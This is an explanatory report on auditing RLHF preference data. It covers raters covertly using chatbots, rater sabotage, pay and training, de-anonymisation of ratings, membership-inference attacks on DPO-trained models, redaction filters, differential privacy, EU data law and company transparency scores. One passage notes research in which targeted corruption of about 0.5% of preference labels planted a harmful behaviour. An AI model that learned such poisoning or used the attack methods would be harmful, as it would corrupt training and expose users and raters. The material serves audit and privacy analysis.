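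A developer that doesn't notice the practice will store AI feedback as human feedback. This can make the data look better. Suppose 69% of raters would choose the warm response to the presenter and the rest would choose the blunt one. Two raters picked at random would agree about 57% of the time. Now suppose a fifth of the raters copy their answer from the same chatbot, which always picks the warm response. Agreement rises to about 63%, and apparent support for the warm response rises from 69% to 75%. Someone who checked only inter-rater agreement would think quality had improved.

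Reviewers look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI, such as too many dashes, and very fast work. A document that Cox saw forbids them to use AI detection software, which it calls unreliable, and advises them to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". Most of these signs appear in written critiques, but a contractor who asks a chatbot which response is better and then selects that response leaves no text to inspect, so the time taken may be the only clue.

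The document also tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because explanations could help contractors hide AI use. This precaution is sensible, but it makes a false accusation harder to contest for someone who writes stiffly or works quickly. The developer may then discard honest ratings along with the automated ones. An auditor would want to see the excluded records and the reviewer's reasons for each decision.

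Auditors would also need to know what happened to a dismissed contractor's earlier work. Mercor's statement covers removing the person from the project but not the ratings they had already supplied. If those ratings stayed in the training data, dismissing the contractor protected only later batches.

### Choosing the wrong answer on purpose

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage training. They doubted this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating responses.

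That is probably right for sabotage without a particular target. If one of 200 raters always reversed their choice, the 69% support for the warm response would fall to 68.8%. A rater who chose at random would have half that effect. But if everyone does the same amount of work, one rater in 200 supplies 0.5% of the labels, and in research that *SAFER* reviewed, attackers who chose which records to corrupt were able to plant a harmful behaviour with that share.

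An auditor could use rater IDs to detect indiscriminate sabotage if several people had judged the same items. In the presenter example, two honest raters would agree about 57% of the time. An honest rater would agree with someone choosing at random 50% of the time, and with someone reversing every choice about 43% of the time. If all the items were this divisive and people judged independently, about 50 shared items would separate the person reversing choices from an honest rater by two standard errors, a common threshold for statistical evidence. Separating the random chooser would take nearly 200. Both numbers would be lower if the items were easier to judge.

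However, low agreement would not reveal a motive. The only evidence that some of the bad labels were deliberate is the testimony of this one anonymous contractor.

### Time limits, training and pay

Contractors on Project Lily reportedly earn more than $50 an hour, but many other AI data workers earn far less. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America produced with TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 in-depth interviews. Survey respondents earned a median of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year, and a quarter of them relied on public assistance.

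The survey's respondents are not a representative sample of preference raters. "Data worker" covers a range of jobs, and one person quoted in the report, Kirn Gill II, rates the quality of search results for Google products. A union campaigning for better conditions conducted the survey, and its web page invites other data workers to send in their stories. People with grievances may be more willing to respond to its survey. A random sample of 160 people would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way on a result near 87%, and self-selection could add a much larger error.

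In the survey, 87% of respondents, about 139 people, said they were regularly assigned tasks for which they lacked adequate training. That isn't a rate for the whole industry, but it is enough people to show that the problem isn't confined to a few projects or complainants. The survey doesn't show how much the lack of training affected their work. Some may have learned quickly on the job, while others may have kept guessing.

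Poor rater training could affect preference data in ways that are hard to detect later. A rater who doesn't understand a medical question may pick the more confident response, and a reward model would learn from that choice as if an expert had made it. Agreement between raters would not necessarily reveal the mistake, because other untrained raters might pick the same response for the same reason.

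Time pressure could have a similar effect. Many of the workers had an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those workers felt it was often too short for accurate work. If two responses explained a tax rule differently, a rater with only enough time to read them would probably judge by length, tone and layout instead of checking the rule. The rater might then favor lists and bold type, as Arena voters did even without a deadline.

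The way companies pay may make the pressure worse. Two thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. Unpaid waiting gives workers a reason to accept whatever task appears, including one they are not ready for, and to finish it quickly. This is an inference that the survey did not test.

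The Communications Workers of America also lists unclear evaluation metrics as a sign that workers lack control over their work. When raters don't know how the company will score them, they may try to guess what a reviewer would choose. Their answers would then agree more often, but partly because they were all predicting the same reviewer. The rule against telling contractors why a reviewer suspects AI use could encourage such guessing, though Cox's interviews concern different projects and probably different people.

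### Comparing the accounts with the records

A full preference log could help an auditor check some of these accounts, but the evidence for others is in documents that don't belong in a preference dataset.

| Reported problem | What a full log could show | What else an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that shift and clash | Whether choices changed with each guideline version | Every version, and the advice supervisors gave in chat channels |
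| Time limits that are too short | How long each judgement took | The limit, and whether the company penalised people who exceeded it |
| Inadequate training | Errors on items with known answers, by rater and date | Training materials and a record of who completed them |
| Raters using AI | Very fast judgements and suspiciously similar comments | The rules on AI use, the grounds for each dismissal and the fate of earlier labels |
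| Unpaid waiting | Long gaps between judgements | Pay records and the hours when work was available |
| Deliberately bad choices | Unusually low agreement with other raters | An interview, and even then the person might not admit it |

Chat channels deserve particular attention because the replies in them can work as unofficial guidelines. Contractors on OpenAI projects use Slack to ask one another for advice, and Cox reports that many post an example with the question "Is this AI?" If a supervisor tells a group that one emoji is acceptable, their ratings may change even if the written guide does not. The discussion could also make later judgements less independent, as Coyne noted of Anthropic's early raters.

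Records can also make working conditions look better than they were. Suppose a task has a ten-minute limit and a rater spends fifteen minutes on it, but logs only ten to avoid a penalty. An auditor who relied on the logged time would conclude that the limit was adequate, and could find out about the unlogged time only by asking the raters. None of the sources reports this practice.

Raters who speak publicly take a risk. Cox granted the contractors anonymity because they were not allowed to talk to the press, and the Communications Workers of America wants workers to be able to organise without fear of breaking restrictive non-disclosure agreements. These restrictions bias the available testimony in ways that are hard to correct, because they silence some raters with serious complaints and also deter contented raters, who have little reason to risk their jobs to say the work is fine.

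An auditor could reduce this bias by confidentially interviewing a random sample of raters from the log, including people who had left or been dismissed. The developer might not know their names, since outside firms often recruit the raters and may give the developer only a code for each one. The auditor would then need the recruiting firm's cooperation as well as the developer's, and a promise from both that raters could answer freely.

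## What the records reveal about users and raters

An auditor who wants to interview raters must be able to trace a code in the log to a person, and other people with the same log might be able to do so too. The risk differs for users and raters. Most of what users would want to hide is in the prompts they wrote. Raters may leave no text, but a full log uses one code to link their choices, their working hours and sometimes their age, country and education.

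### Identifying people from their ratings

The best-known demonstration that ratings can identify people used film ratings. In 2006, Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered $1 million for a better recommendation program. It removed the subscribers' names and told customers they probably couldn't reliably find even their own ratings in the data.

*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that a subscriber's record can be identified in an anonymised dataset of film ratings. The program it describes starts with a few facts that an acquaintance might know about a subscriber, such as which films the person rated, how highly and roughly when. It scores every record by how well it fits these facts, giving more weight to films that few people rated. It reports a match only if the best record scores well above the second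 best, so it can also detect when the person isn't in the dataset.

In simulations, eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. With dates accurate to three days, two ratings were enough to single out 68%. Without dates, an attacker who knew someone's ratings of eight less popular films, again with up to two mistakes, could still single out 84% of subscribers.

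The researchers then tried the program on a few dozen people who had posted ratings publicly on the film website IMDb. It matched two of them to records in the Netflix data. The best match was 28 standard deviations ahead of the runner-up in one case and 15 in the other. From one subscriber's private ratings, the researchers could guess at political and religious views that the person's public ratings did not reveal. They could not confirm either match, and they describe this part as a proof of concept that can't show what share of people an attacker could identify.

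The attack works because each subscriber rated only a few of the thousands of films available, so hardly any two records are alike. A preference log may be even easier to search in this respect, because usually only a few raters judge each comparison. Suppose a project employs 10,000 raters and three of them judge each item. Someone who knows that a person judged a certain item can narrow the search from 10,000 raters' records to three, without knowing what that person chose. Knowing a second item the person judged would usually be enough to identify that person's record.

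However, an attacker has to know which items the person judged. People chat about films, but raters often work under confidentiality agreements and don't post their comparisons publicly, so a stranger would struggle to identify them. Colleagues who have seen a rater's examples in a chat channel would find it easier, as would the recruiting firm, which could compare its pay records with the times in the log. A rater who criticised the guidelines in a written comment may have more to fear from that firm than from the public.

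### What users tell a chatbot

An attacker may not need matching to identify a user, because the prompt can contain the user's name. *Trust No Bot* (2024) analysed a sample of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. WildChat's users did not have to create an account or enter personal information, but their conversations still contained what the paper calls "deeply personal self-disclosures". The researchers sorted the conversations by task and sensitive topic, and told WildChat's maintainers about the sensitive examples before publishing.

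They also argue that existing tools for finding personal information are too limited because they look for identifiers such as names and phone numbers. Suppose the panicking presenter writes, "I'm giving the nine o'clock talk at tomorrow's cardiology meeting and I've started drinking again." The message contains no name, address or phone number, but anyone with the meeting's programme could work out who wrote it.

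People who use a chatbot without an account may be more candid than a company's ordinary customers, so WildChat is weak evidence of how often such disclosures appear in a commercial log. But a commercial log can include more than the conversation, such as the memory summaries that some Project Lily contractors saw.

### Whether a model reveals its training records

A trained model can reveal information about a preference log even if the developer has never released the log. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record tries to find out whether the developer trained on it. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks on preference data in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*.

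Their attacker has a prompt and two responses. For each response, the attacker divides the probability that the trained model gives it, π, by the probability from the model before preference training, π₀. The score for the pair is the difference:

score = π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) − π(rejected) / π₀(rejected).

A high score suggests that training widened the gap between the two responses in this pair. The researchers measured success by the chance that a record used in training scores higher than one that wasn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They compared DPO with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in classic RLHF.

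| Trained model | Dataset | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Answers on Stack Exchange, ranked by votes | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2, smallest version | The same | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Generated film reviews, with positive ones preferred | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2, smallest version | The same | 0.77 | 0.55 |

DPO trains the main model directly on the preference pairs, so it can memorise them, while PPO uses the pairs only to train the reward model. PPO's extra privacy did not make the model worse in the Stack Exchange experiment, where Mistral earned a higher average reward with PPO than with DPO. The film task was easier. Mistral could tell chosen from rejected reviews more than 90% of the time after training on a fifth of the data, so there was little need to memorise individual pairs.

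Feng and colleagues attacked the finished models, not the reward model. Their experiment therefore can't rule out that letting researchers query a reward model, as some advocates of openness recommend, would expose training records that the finished model doesn't reveal.

The attack needs exact probabilities from both the trained model and a reference model, and companies with closed chatbots generally reveal neither. In the Stack Exchange experiments, a related model of a different size was a good enough reference, with scores of 0.86 to 0.88. Even an attack that scores 0.93 can produce many false alarms. If the values the attack assigned to training records and to other records followed bell curves of equal width, an attacker could catch about 80% of the training records while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. If 100 of 10,000 candidate records had been used in training, the attacker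 would flag about 80 records correctly and 990 wrongly.

An attacker who already has the conversation also learns little about the user from this test, except that the company trained on it. The user might want to know that too, for instance after opting out of training, so the test could be useful in an audit. The test reveals nothing about who rated the responses. The Stack Exchange preferences came from visitors' combined votes, so the experiment can't show whether a model leaks an individual rater's choices.

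### Asking for consent

PRISM's participants joined a research project and gave informed consent before they began chatting. This is a good way to build a dataset for publication.

Developers would find it harder to get meaningful consent from a chatbot's users, who came for help with something else. A user who agrees to let a company improve its models has not obviously agreed to let strangers read the conversation. Users also cannot consent for other people, such as a colleague whose illness they describe. If someone changes their mind after publication, the developer can delete its own copy but not the copies others have downloaded.

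Consent also affects what people write. The presenter would probably not mention drinking to a chatbot if a notice above the text box said that researchers would publish the chat. A dataset made only from such conversations would be safer, but it would contain fewer of the sensitive requests where a model's behaviour matters most.

Paid raters know that the company records their work, but unlike users, they may lose their job if they refuse. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that they are happy for others to see the records.

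### Automatic redaction

Anyone can download the Privacy Filter that OpenAI runs on conversations before contractors read them. It is a small language model that labels every token in a text as harmless or as belonging to one of eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Another program can then delete or replace the labelled parts.

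OpenAI (2026) published the filter's error rates in its model card. Recall is the share of personal details that the filter finds, measured here in tokens.

| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Large synthetic benchmark in several languages | 98% |
| Synthetic medical and legal questions | 80% |
| Short English examples with a clue before the detail, such as "my home landline number" | 86% |
| The same kind of example with the clue after the detail | 71% |
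| The detail alone, without a clue | 58% |

The 98% figure is a poor guide to how well the filter would work on a preference log. Suppose each conversation contains five personal details and the filter misses each one independently. If it finds 98% of them, it will clean about 90% of the conversations completely. If it finds 80%, it will completely clean only about a third, so in a log of 100,000 such conversations, about 67,000 would still contain at least one personal detail.

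Further training can fix some of these errors. The medical and legal questions contained unusual kinds of account numbers, and recall rose to 96% after OpenAI trained the filter on a tenth of the available examples from that dataset. A developer could do the same with examples from its own log, though someone would first have to read and label them. Other errors are harder to fix. The filter found only 41% of address tokens, even when a clue came before them. It also had trouble when a user gave a private number a nickname early in a conversation and revealed the number much later. In a test on 13 languages outside the main benchmark, recall ranged from 80% in Hausa to 93% in Portuguese.

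Better recall would not protect the presenter, because none of the filter's eight categories covers drinking or a nine o'clock talk. OpenAI designed the filter to focus on identifiers and often to keep context that isn't strongly linked to a person. It warns users that the filter does not guarantee anonymity.

Excess redaction is also a problem because, as OpenAI notes, it can remove context that people need for "review, auditing, or downstream decision-making". If two responses differ only in the date they give for a user's appointment, and the filter masks both dates, an auditor could not tell whether the rater chose the correct one. A developer can adjust the filter to miss fewer details at the risk of more unnecessary deletions, or the reverse, so an auditor would need to know which settings the developer used and how much text the filter removed.

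### Removing or blurring rater data

Redacting prompts does little to protect raters, whose risk comes from the links between their records. Deleting rater IDs, as most public datasets do, would stop someone who knows one of a rater's choices from using it to find the rest. It would also stop auditors from checking individual raters, for example to find one who reversed every choice. Auditors could still tell how often raters chose paragraphs over lists, but not whether the same raters kept doing so.

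Less drastic changes would preserve some of these checks:

| Original field | Less revealing version | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent rater ID | A new code for each person every week | Changes in one person's judgement over the whole project |
| Exact time of each judgement | Seconds taken, and the week | Night work and long gaps between tasks |
| Age, country and education | Broad groups, or totals for all raters | Whether a small group of raters was outvoted or dismissed |
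| Written comments | A category for each reason | Copied wording and signs of chatbot use |

Blurring the data is weak protection if each person's records stay linked. The Netflix attack worked with dates that were off by two weeks, and mostly worked without dates. Codes that change weekly protect better because they split a long record into short ones, although someone who knew a few items from each week could rejoin them.

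Demographic data needs particular care because groups of raters are small. A project that records ten countries, six age groups, two genders and four levels of education has 480 possible combinations. If it had 200 raters and each combination were equally likely, about two thirds of them would be the only person with their combination. Real groups are less evenly distributed, so fewer raters would be unique, but those who were would often belong to minorities whose treatment an auditor might want to check.

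### Adding noise to the choices

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a guess about what an attacker knows. It limits how much any result can depend on one record. A procedure M satisfies it with privacy parameter ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set of results S,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. In the simplest version for binary choices, a program randomly flips some of them before anyone sees the data. It keeps each choice with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 0.73 when ε = 1, and otherwise flips it. A rater whose record shows the blunt response can then plausibly say that they chose the warm one. With ε = 1, someone who had thought the two equally likely before seeing the record would now put the chance that the rater chose the blunt response at 73%.

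Suppose that 60% of raters truly prefer the warm response. The noisy records will contain the 60% whose choices the program kept 73% of the time, and the 40% whose choices it flipped 27% of the time:

0.60 × 0.731 + 0.40 × 0.269 = 0.546.

The preference appears as about 55%. An auditor who knows the flipping rate can recover the true figure by reversing the calculation:

(0.546 − 0.269) / (0.731 − 0.269) = 0.60.

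However, dividing by 0.462 also increases the random error. With n records, the variance of the estimate is 0.546 × 0.454 / (n × 0.462²), or about 1.16/n. Without the noise, it would be 0.60 × 0.40 / n, or 0.24/n. The auditor therefore needs about 4.8 times as many records for the same precision, or 4,800 instead of 1,000. A large developer might accept that requirement for an estimate of what raters prefer overall.

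Other checks lose more precision. If two raters agree on 70% of items, their noisy records will agree on only about 54%, because the program may have flipped either choice. Measuring their agreement as precisely as without the noise would take about 26 times as many shared items. Few pairs of raters are likely to share that many, so an auditor would find it very hard to identify an unreliable rater.

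The privacy guarantee also gets weaker as a person's choices accumulate. If all 10,000 raters judged the same 100 evenly divided items and an attacker knew one person's original answers, about 73 of those answers would match that person's noisy record. A stranger's record would match about 50, give or take five, so the attacker could usually pick out the right record. To give a rater who made 1,000 choices a total ε of 1, the program would have to keep each choice with a probability of 0.50025, and the auditor would need about four million times as many records. Flipping the choices also doesn't hide which items a person judged or anything in the users' prompts.

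Adding noise to totals distorts the results far less than adding it to individual records. If 1,000 raters each cast one vote, adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 votes to the total gives ε = 1 and shifts the percentage by about 0.14 points. Someone must hold the original records to do this, and protecting a rater who cast many of the votes would require much more noise. Differential privacy therefore suits the figures an auditor publishes better than the records the auditor examines. Developers can also apply it during training, which Feng and colleagues mention as a possible defence against membership inference but did not test.

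### Sharing coded records under European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous data. European law calls data pseudonymised when codes replace the names in it and the key is kept separately. In January 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, said that such data remains personal if additional information could link it to someone, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025).

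That September, the Court of Justice of the EU's ruling in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) made the answer depend more on who holds the data. The case began after the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed. An EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, each with a random code, and kept the only key to the codes. The agency had added the codes so that it could later prove it had considered every comment. Some commenters complained that the agency had not told them Deloitte would receive their data.

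The Court of Justice of the EU held that the comments were still personal data for the agency, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters in other ways, such as by comparing the comments with other information. The Court did not decide whether Deloitte met these conditions. It set aside the lower court's judgment, which had favoured the agency, and sent the case back.

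The Court also held that the agency's duty to inform people did not depend on whether Deloitte could identify them. When an organisation collects people's data, it must tell them which recipients, or at least which kinds of recipient, will get it, partly so that they can refuse. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but courts are supposed to interpret that regulation in line with the GDPR.

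For a developer, this means that removing names before a transfer is not enough. Constantin points out that OpenAI's duty doesn't depend on whether a contractor could work out who wrote a prompt. The same reasoning would apply to an outside auditor, so a developer that wants to allow audits should list auditors among the possible recipients before it collects chats and ratings. If its notice for an existing log left them out, it may have trouble sharing that log lawfully, however well it codes the records. A regulator might be in a better position, because the regulation in the case does not count a public authority as a recipient when it obtains data for a particular inquiry.

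The ruling probably protects raters as well as users. The Court reasoned that an opinion is necessarily linked to the person who holds it, so it did not need to examine what each comment was about. A rater's own preference seems to be such an opinion. It is less clear whether the ruling covers judgments a rater makes by applying the developer's guidelines, since everyone in the dispute accepted that the comments were personal views. But a record of those judgments still shows how a particular person did their job, and a cautious developer would treat it as personal data.

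The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted for consultation in July, discusses the idea that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) explains an exception for processors, which are firms that handle data on someone else's behalf. Whether data is personal for a processor depends on whether the organisation it works for can identify people from it. A contractor that rates coded chats for a developer is therefore probably handling personal data, even without the key. An independent auditor that decides for itself what to examine may not be a processor, in which case its own ability to identify people would matter.

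The draft presumes that data is anonymous if it passes three tests. The first is that no combination of details is unique to one person, the second is that nobody can link a record to the same person's record in another dataset, and the third is that nobody can use the data to draw a specific conclusion that could affect someone's rights or interests. A log with permanent rater IDs would probably fail the first test for the same reason the Netflix data would. If it also showed each rater's error rate, it might fail the third. If data fails a test, the developer has to analyse the risk further, but the data is not automatically personal.

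An auditor's promise not to identify anyone would help, but Stephenson Harwood reports that the EDPB considers such contracts insufficient without technical measures, because the parties can change or ignore them. An auditor who works in the developer's secure room and can't bring in other datasets has a stronger case for treating the records as anonymous than one who receives a copy. Published records are the hardest to defend as anonymous, since the readers could include a user's relatives or a rater's employer. Developers may have to repeat their assessments, because the EDPB expects AI agents to make identifying people faster and cheaper.

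These rules may change. The European Commission proposed writing parts of the 2025 ruling into the GDPR's definition of personal data, and the EDPB objected. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. They still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

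## What companies disclose, and the costs and secrets they cite

Privacy law restricts what a company can share about individual users and raters, but it does not stop the company from publishing its rater guidelines, its pay rates or the number of comparisons it collected. Few companies publish even these. Some give no reason, while others cite competition, confidentiality or security.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

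The broadest survey of company disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce. Foundation models are large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth zero or one point. Two scorers graded the disclosures, and companies could reply and add information.

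*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports an average company score of 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall since 2024 may reflect harder questions, because the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and raised the standard for several of them. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, and the researchers themselves gathered the information on six companies, including Anthropic.

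The December 2025 edition was still the latest a year later. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models that edition covers, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Meta's Llama 4, all of which now have successors.

Six of the indicators directly concern human feedback, and the table shows how six of the companies did on them. AI21 Labs and Writer, like IBM, sell mainly to businesses.

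| Indicator | What earns the point | Scored 1 | Scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User data in training | Naming the products that supplied the most user data, up to five, or stating that none did | IBM, AI21, Writer, Meta | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Notice to users | Explaining how users of those products learn about this | IBM, AI21, Writer, Meta, Anthropic | OpenAI |
| New human-generated data | Naming the largest sources, such as a vendor or an in-house team | IBM, AI21 | Writer, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI |
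| Instructions | Disclosing what the company told each source to do | IBM, AI21, Writer | Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Labour practices | Disclosing pay, main countries and protections, or stating that the company does not know | IBM, AI21, Writer | Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI |
| External data access | Naming a financially independent body with direct access to the training data | IBM | AI21, Writer, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI |

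All but the last of these belong to a group of 12 indicators on data acquisition, where the average score was 31%. IBM earned all 12 points, AI21 earned 11, Writer 7, Meta 4, Anthropic 3 and OpenAI 1. OpenAI's point was for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. An average of 31% means the other seven companies earned about 10 of their 84 possible points combined. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the index team, reports that xAI and Midjourney shared no information about the data used to build their models.

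### What a point means

In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM states that it acquired no new human-generated data and does not train on its customers' prompts. Because IBM reported having no raters, the scorers gave it the points for raters, instructions and labour practices. That is a reasonable way to score a company without raters, but it means that the most transparent company in the index offers no example of how to disclose a preference log.

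IBM may still have used human judgements that someone else collected. The index defines "new" data as data acquired specifically to build the model, and it counts ready-made preference data as a public dataset. A company that trained on HH-RLHF could therefore truthfully report no new human-generated data. IBM also licenses data from Scale, presumably the data-labelling firm Scale AI, but does not say what that data is. The index gives Scale AI as an example of a possible source of new human-generated data.

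Writer earned the point for labour practices by stating that it was unaware of its suppliers' practices. Anthropic publishes wellbeing standards for the vendors that supply its crowd workers, but not what those workers earn, and it did not get the point. Giving credit for a statement like Writer's rewards companies that never ask their suppliers, though there is some logic to it, since a company can't disclose what it doesn't know.

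Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* gives the size of the company's alignment data as 20 million pairs, more than 100 times the size of HH-RLHF. Writer describes annotators who ranked responses for direct preference optimisation by helpfulness, factual accuracy and fit with the user's intent. Human judgements of all 20 million pairs would have cost at least $20 million at Lambert's minimum price of $1 each, while AI judgements at less than one cent each would have cost under $200,000. Models probably supplied many of the labels, but the disclosure earns its point for data size without stating how many came from people and how many from models.

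Writer's answers also aren't fully consistent. The company listed web content and business partnerships as its sources of new human-generated data, but added hired annotators and medical and legal experts when asked about instructions. The scorers gave it no point for sources, partly because they could not tell how these sources related to the licensed and web data.

Of the companies in the table, only AI21 earned all three points about raters by describing people it employs. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* describes an in-house team in Israel that looks for bias, toxicity, misinformation, contradictions and outdated or wrong answers, writes better versions of poor responses, and compares new models with old ones. Team members earn between $60,000 and $150,000 a year, depending on role. That range may include people who do more than rate responses.

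This is only a summary of the instructions, though the scorers accepted it. Neither the warm response to the panicking presenter nor the blunt one is biased, toxic or false, so the summary would not help predict which one an AI21 rater would choose. The full guidelines might specify which to prefer, or they might leave the choice to the rater's taste.

The index measures what companies say publicly, and the researchers do not check datasets or payrolls to see whether it is true. The index includes a sample answer for each indicator, and AI21's statement that people choose between responses from an early version of its model matches the sample almost word for word, with the names of its own models filled in. The statement may well be accurate, and a company has good reason to follow the format it is given, but the scorers had no way to check.

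A company could earn a perfect score truthfully and still leave out most of what an auditor would want to know. None of the 100 indicators covers how often raters agreed, how many there were, or what share of preference labels came from models. The indicator for data size explicitly excludes data the company acquired but did not use, so a developer need not reveal how many judgements it discarded. The questions about human-generated data cover only the five largest sources by volume, which could exclude a small project that determined how warm a chatbot sounds.

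### From InstructGPT to current system cards

OpenAI disclosed much more about its raters in 2022. For InstructGPT, it published the rater guidelines, how it selected raters, their nationalities and ages, and the number of prompts used at each stage of training, but it did not publish the raters' comparisons.

For o3, released three years later, the relevant disclosure is part of one sentence. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes the system card's statement that the training data included information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Readers cannot tell from this whether the trainers compared responses, wrote them or did something else. OpenAI is no more specific in its EU training summary for GPT-5.2, which lists "human-generated text" among its sources.

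The difference is partly due to the type of document. The InstructGPT paper introduced a training method to other researchers, who expected details of the experiment, while a system card mainly reports how a finished product performed in safety tests. This explains why the information is missing from the system card, but OpenAI could still publish it elsewhere.

The 2022 guidelines are also a poor guide to current practice. The leaked Project Lily documents, with their advice on emojis and "AI-speak", show that OpenAI's instructions have changed. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the index's scorers gave Anthropic no point for the rater instructions described in its early work on RLHF because it was unclear whether the company still used them.

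Anthropic's more recent statements have changed little. The Claude 4 system card describes crowd workers' tasks in the same words as the September 2026 card, so a reader can't tell whether the work stayed the same or Anthropic just reused the sentence.

Anthropic's EU summary leaves open one of the gaps that lost it a point in the index. The scorers could not tell which Anthropic products supplied user data for Claude 4. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab, finds that the summary for that later model does not name the products either. The assessment gives the summary 56.45% for transparency and 48.92% for usefulness.

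Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* credits Meta for identifying Facebook, Instagram and its chatbot, Meta AI, as sources. But Meta's phrase "people's interactions with Meta AI" could mean the conversations, users' ratings or both. Meta's entry is "Not disclosed" for new human-generated data, instructions and labour practices.

### How open the open projects are

A company can release a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without releasing the human feedback used to train it. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba release model weights but averaged only 30 points in the index.

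Lambert observes that no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. This holds for the two open developers that did well in the index. IBM reports no new human data to release. AI21 has human preference data, but states that no third party has direct access to its training data.

Other projects meet part of the standard. HH-RLHF consists of human comparisons, but the model Anthropic built with such data is closed. OLMo 3's developers published its preference pairs, but models produced the labels. PRISM and Community Alignment document who made each choice and under what instructions, but their makers built them for research, not to train a particular open model.

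NVIDIA's HelpSteer series probably comes closest to Lambert's standard for "fully open". The recent HelpSteer2-Preference adds comparisons to a dataset of ratings, and HelpSteer3-Preference contains human judgements on a range of tasks and languages. Lambert does not explain which part of his standard the series fails to meet, so someone with a looser definition might count HelpSteer as an exception.

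The shortage of open data leads some research teams to use substitutes for human preferences. Lambert reports that many new teams use AI feedback or an existing reward model instead. This saves money, but the teams also inherit the preferences of whoever built the model they rely on, usually without records to check where those preferences came from.

### What releasing the records would cost

Human preference data is expensive to collect. At Lambert's prices of $1 to $10 or more per comparison, a dataset the size of HH-RLHF would cost between $170,000 and $1.7 million. He puts a small six-week contract at $500,000, so a year of them back to back would cost about $4.3 million, and a large developer probably runs several at once. The leading companies' spending is hard to establish. Anthropic declined to disclose even the total cost of building Claude 4 for the index.

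A developer has already spent this money by the time anyone asks to see the records, so the cost of collection is relevant to disclosure only if rivals could use the records without paying for them. The direct costs of disclosure are documenting, storing and redacting the data.

Documentation should cost little if the developer plans for it. Lambert describes rater guidelines as intricate documents that the developer and the vendor agree on before collection begins, so they would already exist when the developer came to publish them. Saving the guideline version with each judgement adds one field to a database. Working out years later which version a rater had used could be very expensive, or impossible if nobody kept the old versions.

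Storage costs even less. A comparison of 1,000 tokens takes up about four kilobytes as plain text, so half a million of them would take up about two gigabytes. A secure system for outside examiners would cost more, mainly in staff time. Some companies already have part of such a system. IBM, for example, keeps its training data in a store with controlled access and a log of who has used it.

Redaction is the largest cost if the developer wants to publish everything. Automatic filters miss too many personal details for a cautious company to rely on them alone, so people would have to read the records. A thousand tokens is about 750 words, which takes roughly three minutes to read. The next table estimates the wages for reading every record bought under a $500,000 contract. It uses the typical data worker's pay from the union survey for cheap comparisons and a Project Lily contractor's pay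 for expensive ones.

| | Comparisons at $1 | Comparisons at $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Number bought for $500,000 | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Hours needed to read them all | 25,000 | 2,500 |
| Reader's hourly pay | $15 | $50 |
| Cost of reading | $375,000 | $125,000 |
| Added to the original cost | 75% | 25% |

These rough figures leave out management, a vendor's profit and second readings, and real conversations may be much longer. A good filter could reduce the work by picking out records that obviously need attention. But by this estimate, redacting a full log for publication could be a serious expense, especially when the comparisons themselves were cheap.

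Reading a sample of 2,000 records, by contrast, would take about 100 hours and cost $1,500 to $5,000 in wages, at most 1% of the contract. Cost is therefore a reasonable objection to publishing a complete log, but a weak one to publishing guidelines or letting an auditor read a sample.

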